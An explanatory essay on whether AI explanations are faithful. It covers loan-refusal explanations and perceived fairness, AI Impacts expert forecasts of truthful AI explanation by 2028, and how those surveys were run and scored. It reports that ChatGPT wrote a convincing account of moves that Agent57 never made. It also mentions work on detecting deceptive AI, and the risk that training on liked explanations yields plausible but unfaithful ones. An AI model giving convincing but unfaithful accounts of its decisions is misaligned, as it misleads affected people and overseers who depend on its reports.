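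Loan officers have difficulty learning from experience because a borrower may take years to default, and an officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An explanation would be more useful to them if they could test it immediately. For example, they could check the claim "this applicant would score 55 in another postcode" by running the model once.

An explanation can also improve someone's understanding of a model without changing what they decide. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and co-authors, who turned SHAP values into short stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values, but they were no more or less likely to agree with the model. This evidence comes from people rather than from the AI predictors used in tests of simulatability.

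### Whether a refusal feels fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how explanations affect people's sense of justice. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer had decided against somebody, for example by refusing a loan, and compared four styles of explanation:

- **Input influence** lists each factor with a number for how much it counted.
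- **Sensitivity** states how much a factor would have had to differ to change the result, like a counterfactual.
- **Case-based** describes a similar person from the past and what happened to them.
- **Demographic** gives statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people, who talked through 15 cases each. Some objected to any judgment based on statistics about others. One person thought a deduction of 7 points for existing debts was out of proportion. Another approved of refusing a man a loan while telling him what would have got it approved, saying "reject him, but give him alternatives". People tended to think an outcome was undeserved if it depended on something the person affected could not control, such as their birthplace.

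In the second experiment, 325 people online each saw 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style mostly made no significant difference to how fair the decisions seemed. Loans were a partial exception, but the published statistics suggest that style accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how fair people rated the loan process.

The third experiment gave 65 people all four styles for the same fictional person, whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down. This time, the style accounted for about 8% of the variation in how fair the loan process seemed. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently against sensitivity explanations. Applicants usually receive only one letter, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to how real applicants would react.

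Across the cases, people who thought the process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.69). People who felt they understood the process also tended to think it was fair, but this correlation was weaker (0.40). These are correlations, so people may have felt they understood a decision partly because they agreed with it.

Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations without using a real model, and participants still judged how fair the decisions were. Perceived fairness therefore cannot be evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model. The sensitivity style would also suit the fictional lender's true but selective sentence about debt. The refusal would seem more deserved because the applicant can usually do something about debt.

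### Spotting discrimination and winning appeals

There is much less evidence on whether explanations help people expose unfair decisions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a paper on human–AI collaboration, cites the study *Looks Can Mislead*. According to the study's full title, explanations that list features do not reliably make AI-assisted decisions fairer. Explanations that would reveal discrimination also don't help if nobody reads them. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes research by the economist Alex Chan on why people avoid AI explanations that are available to them.

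Evidence about appeals is even scarcer. The participants in Binns and colleagues' experiments judged decisions about fictional people and could not ask for a human review. European law gives some applicants a right to contest automated decisions, but apparently no experiment has tested whether a better explanation makes their challenges more likely to succeed.

Such an experiment could give people a mixture of sound and unsound refusals, vary the letters, and count how many refusals of each kind people got overturned. It would have to count both, because if a letter led everyone to appeal, they would get more unsound refusals overturned without being any better at recognising them. The considerate letter about debt might instead discourage appeals by people who would have won.

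## Expert forecasts of when AI will explain its decisions truthfully

In surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, most respondents thought AI was unlikely to explain its decisions truthfully by 2028. Respondents expected that within about ten years AI would give explanations that satisfy a layperson, and a chatbot arguably did so a few months after one of the surveys.

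### Two questions that sound alike

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked when certain tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. One task was to explain a machine's choice of moves, for any computer game that machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

The 2016 panel's median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of reaching this milestone, 10 years for an even chance and 15 years for a 90% chance. That put the even chance in 2026. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's June 2023 essay on AI forecasting, gives 2031 as the 2022 survey's median for an even chance. The expected wait had fallen only from ten years to nine in the six years between the surveys.

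Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Among researchers who answered with dates, the expected wait for this milestone fell by 1.8 years. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.8 years to a rise of 1.3, so there may have been no real change. An early version of the paper with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six tasks that the 2023 panel expected to take more than ten years. Explaining game moves is not among them, so the panel gave it at least an even chance of happening by 2033.

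The question about truth was new in 2023. AI Impacts asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. It defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making process in a way that people can understand. It also told respondents that it did not mean the decision itself was correct, so they were forecasting explanation and not justification. These are the answers from 912 researchers:

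| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 5% |

The survey's web page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists 5% for "very unlikely". This must be a misprint, because with that figure the answers add up to only 80%.

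The median researcher chose "unlikely". The table also sets limits on the average probability. If everyone meant the bottom of their range, the average would be

$$\frac{26\times 0 + 35\times 10 + 20\times 40 + 15\times 60 + 5\times 90}{101} \approx 25\%$$

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Even if everyone meant the top of their range, the overall estimate would be about 47%, so the panel as a whole gave truthful explanation less than an even chance by 2028.

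It is less clear what the researchers thought they were forecasting. AI Impacts did not specify how often the AI has to be right or how much it may leave out. Suppose the fictional lender's system correctly reports that debt and postcode together caused the refusal. Two networks can give identical scores through different internal steps, so on a strict reading of "internal decision-making process" the system would also have to describe its own steps correctly. A researcher who accepted a correct account of the inputs could reasonably answer "likely" while a colleague who applied the strict reading answered "very unlikely", even if they agreed about how the technology would develop.

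AI Impacts also asked whether at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and between 649 and 667 researchers answered. One trait was that people could trust the system to explain its actions accurately. The median answer was an even chance, up from "unlikely" for 2028. Part of the increase must come from the wording, because "at least some" systems is a much lower bar than "typical" ones.

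The same panel was far more confident that AI would become fluent. Grace and colleagues report that 81.4% thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 could talk like a human expert on most topics. Many researchers evidently expected systems that could do this but might not give a trustworthy account of their own actions.

### Who answered

Everyone on the 2023 panel had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Grace and colleagues had working email addresses for 18,459 such people, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. They offered everyone $50 after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate. The earlier panels came from only two of the six venues and had 352 members in 2016 (a 21% response rate) and 738 in 2022 (17%). To keep the 2023 survey short, Grace and colleagues asked each person to estimate dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so each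 task received about 250 estimates.

With a response rate of 15%, the results could easily be biased. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people are unlikely to have responded because of strong views about explanation. But when Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. This might matter for the question about true reasons, since company staff are more likely to know about unpublished work on their own models, though it isn't clear whether that knowledge would make them more or less hopeful.

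The panel included researchers from across AI, and most of them probably worked on something other than explaining models. Few had spent much time on long-range questions. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI might outperform people at everything.

### How wording and averaging change the forecast

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability that the milestone would happen by a given year. The two versions produce different forecasts, though they should agree. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

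Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts, compared two versions of the question for ten of the tasks. One version asked for the probability that AI could do the task by a given year, and the other asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. For five of the ten tasks, including explaining game moves, asking for probabilities produced a later forecast. AI Impacts asked about the true reasons for AI decisions only with a fixed year, 2028. If the same pattern applies there, the researchers surveyed might have given more optimistic forecasts if they had been asked to name the year.

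Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The 2023 panel gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and formed one in response to the wording.

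The forecast also depends on how respondents' answers are combined. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and took the mean of the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pointed out that this type of curve often cannot pass through all three points. Using curves that do pass through them barely changed the combined forecast, but taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it considerably.

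Suppose three researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. For 2040 they give 10%, 90% and 99%, so the mean is 66% and the median is 90%. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, so it tends to start below the mean and later overtake it, as Adamczewski found in the survey data. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly for convenience, but has very little confidence that it is the better method.

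Individual forecasts differ widely, whichever method one uses to summarize them as a single number. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance that AI could do them all by 2048, but the middle half of the individual forecasts for that year ranged from 1% to 60%.

These choices affect the dates for the game milestone. The 2016 and 2022 dates are medians of individual answers, whereas the 2033 limit comes from averaged curves that combine both versions of the question. The dates therefore don't show that researchers moved the milestone back by two years. The answers about true reasons avoid this problem because the researchers picked one of five options.

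### A chatbot explains imaginary moves

In early 2023, Levermore judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had publicly achieved. Levermore did not count explaining game moves at first. Then somebody pointed out, to Levermore's surprise, that ChatGPT could explain chess moves. Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT and thought it explained its own moves well. Levermore also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a program that plays Atari video games, spend ten seconds on *Montezuma's Revenge*. ChatGPT gave a very clear summary of what it imagined the program was doing and why. This was just enough to persuade Levermore, whose published table marks the milestone as reached.

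ChatGPT produced an explanation of Agent57's supposed moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* that an intelligent reader found clear, even though Agent57 had made no moves. This shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the system did.

Levermore's verdict is still a reasonable reading of the survey, because the milestone requires only that the explanation *feel* concise and complete to a layperson. But two real games and an imaginary one are thin evidence, because the milestone covers every computer game that machines play well.

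Using real moves would not have made it a test of faithfulness either. A chess program typically chooses a move by calculating many possible continuations and comparing how good the resulting positions are. A chatbot that sees only the position and the move can write that the move protects the king, because chess books are full of such comments. The comment may justify the move well, but it doesn't describe what the program calculated. The chatbot would probably have written something equally sensible about a different move.

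A better test would be to change the position so that the king no longer needs protecting and see whether the program still makes the move. Another would be to check whether reading the explanations makes people better at predicting the program's next moves. The survey's wording requires neither test. An equivalent milestone for lending would be very easy to reach, since "refused for high debt" is concise and would feel complete to most applicants.

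### Other forecasts and what they count as success

Company leaders and researchers have forecast when people will be able to inspect a model's internal workings, which is different from the model explaining its decisions truthfully. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a target of using such inspection to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His forecast was that the field would probably develop something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

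Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing this kind of research at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the following month. He argued that the tools make too many errors and miss too much to establish that a model is not deceiving anyone, so they should be one safeguard among several.

Anthropic could reach its goal without explaining any individual decision to the person affected. A scan might show that a lender's model tends to penalise certain postcodes, but not whether the postcode decided the outcome for one applicant. A system could also explain most of its loan decisions truthfully and still have a rare, dangerous flaw that no scan detects.

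Metaculus, a website where thousands of people compete at forecasting, has two popular questions about when the first general AI will arrive. Alexander notes that both require the AI to explain all its choices to judges. The AI must also pass a Turing test, by convincing people that it is human, and complete several other tasks, which in the harder version include assembling a Lego set. According to Grace and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

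That date is not a forecast for explanation alone, because an AI that explained itself perfectly but could not build the Lego set would still fail. The judges may also be unable to check an explanation against the system's internal states, in which case they would be grading its plausibility, much as Levermore did.

| Forecast or goal | Date | What counts as success | Could a convincing but false explanation pass? |
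|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining game moves | Even chance by 2026 (2016 panel) or 2031 (2022 panel) | A layperson finds the explanation concise and complete | Yes |
| True reasons | "Unlikely" by 2028 | Typical systems correctly explain their internal process | No |
| Trustworthy explanations | Even chance by 2043 | At least some systems explain their actions accurately | No |
| General AI on Metaculus | 2031, as of 2025 | Judges accept the explanations, and the AI passes other tests | Yes, if the judges can't check it |
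| Anthropic's goal | 2027 | Tools reliably detect most problems in a model | Doesn't apply, as no explanation of a decision is necessary |

### The forecasters' record

Levermore graded the 2016 panel with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the panel gave to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The panel did somewhat better, scoring 0.21. Randomly swapping the forecast dates between tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so the panel also had some idea of which tasks were easier.

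The forecast for the game milestone was one of the panel's worst. Levermore's method gave the milestone a probability of only 10% at the cut-off date, so counting it as reached added $(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$ to the sum, while counting it as missed would have added 0.01. That one judgment about ChatGPT raised the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21.

The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones by mid-2023, all before the panel's median dates. The panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the survey went out. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027.

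ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey closed and, according to the judges Alexander relied on, reached five more milestones at once. The panel's median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years, and the forecast for explaining game moves was nine. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the panel expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order.

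Alexander suspects that many researchers give a stock answer, such as five to ten years for anything that sounds moderately hard, whatever year they are asked. The forecasts for the game milestone fit this suspicion well, since researchers expected it to take ten years when asked in 2016 and nine when asked in 2022. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel scored well largely by luck, because a stock answer happened to match the pace of progress for a while.

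Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also had trouble predicting AI progress. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, they brought their predicted date for general AI forward by about 20 years, then delayed it by 15 for no clear reason, and brought it forward again in 2022. On yes/no questions about AI, they beat a simple statistical rule, but by less than they did on other subjects.

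The researchers also expected some advances too soon. In 2016 the panel was 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* within six years, but by 2023 no AI had done so, probably because no major laboratory had seriously tried. Levermore's overall impression was that AI had advanced faster than the panel expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. Explaining a game in words is a writing task, which may be why AI could do it earlier than expected.

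The forecasting record partly supports the inference that truthful explanation will also come early. Researchers gave odds of less than one in ten to things that happened within months, so the fact that 61% called truthful explanation by 2028 unlikely or very unlikely is weak evidence against it.

But for most of the milestones that came early, people can judge the result without knowing how the AI produced it. A programmer can run the code, and a teacher can mark an essay. Developers can also train models to do better at such tasks by rewarding good results. A true explanation of a decision, however, may read exactly like a false one, so rewarding the explanations that people like could make them more plausible but no more faithful.

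*Angry Birds* is perhaps the more instructive precedent, because it shows that an ability nobody works on can fail to appear even while AI advances quickly in related areas. Companies earn money from models that make good decisions, and customers will often accept an explanation of those decisions that is merely convincing. Whether AI can explain its decisions truthfully by 2028 may depend on how many developers decide to train and test for it, and AI Impacts did not ask the researchers to forecast that number.

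More capable AI could make truthful explanations arrive sooner or later. It might speed up research into models' internal states, where current tools still produce false claims. It might also make truthful explanations harder to achieve, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Anyone scoring the 2028 forecast will need a different procedure from Levermore's conversation with ChatGPT. They would have to collect real decisions from typical systems, ask the systems for their reasons, and then change the inputs or internal states to see whether the decisions change as the explanations imply. They would also have to decide in advance what share of wrong explanations to allow.
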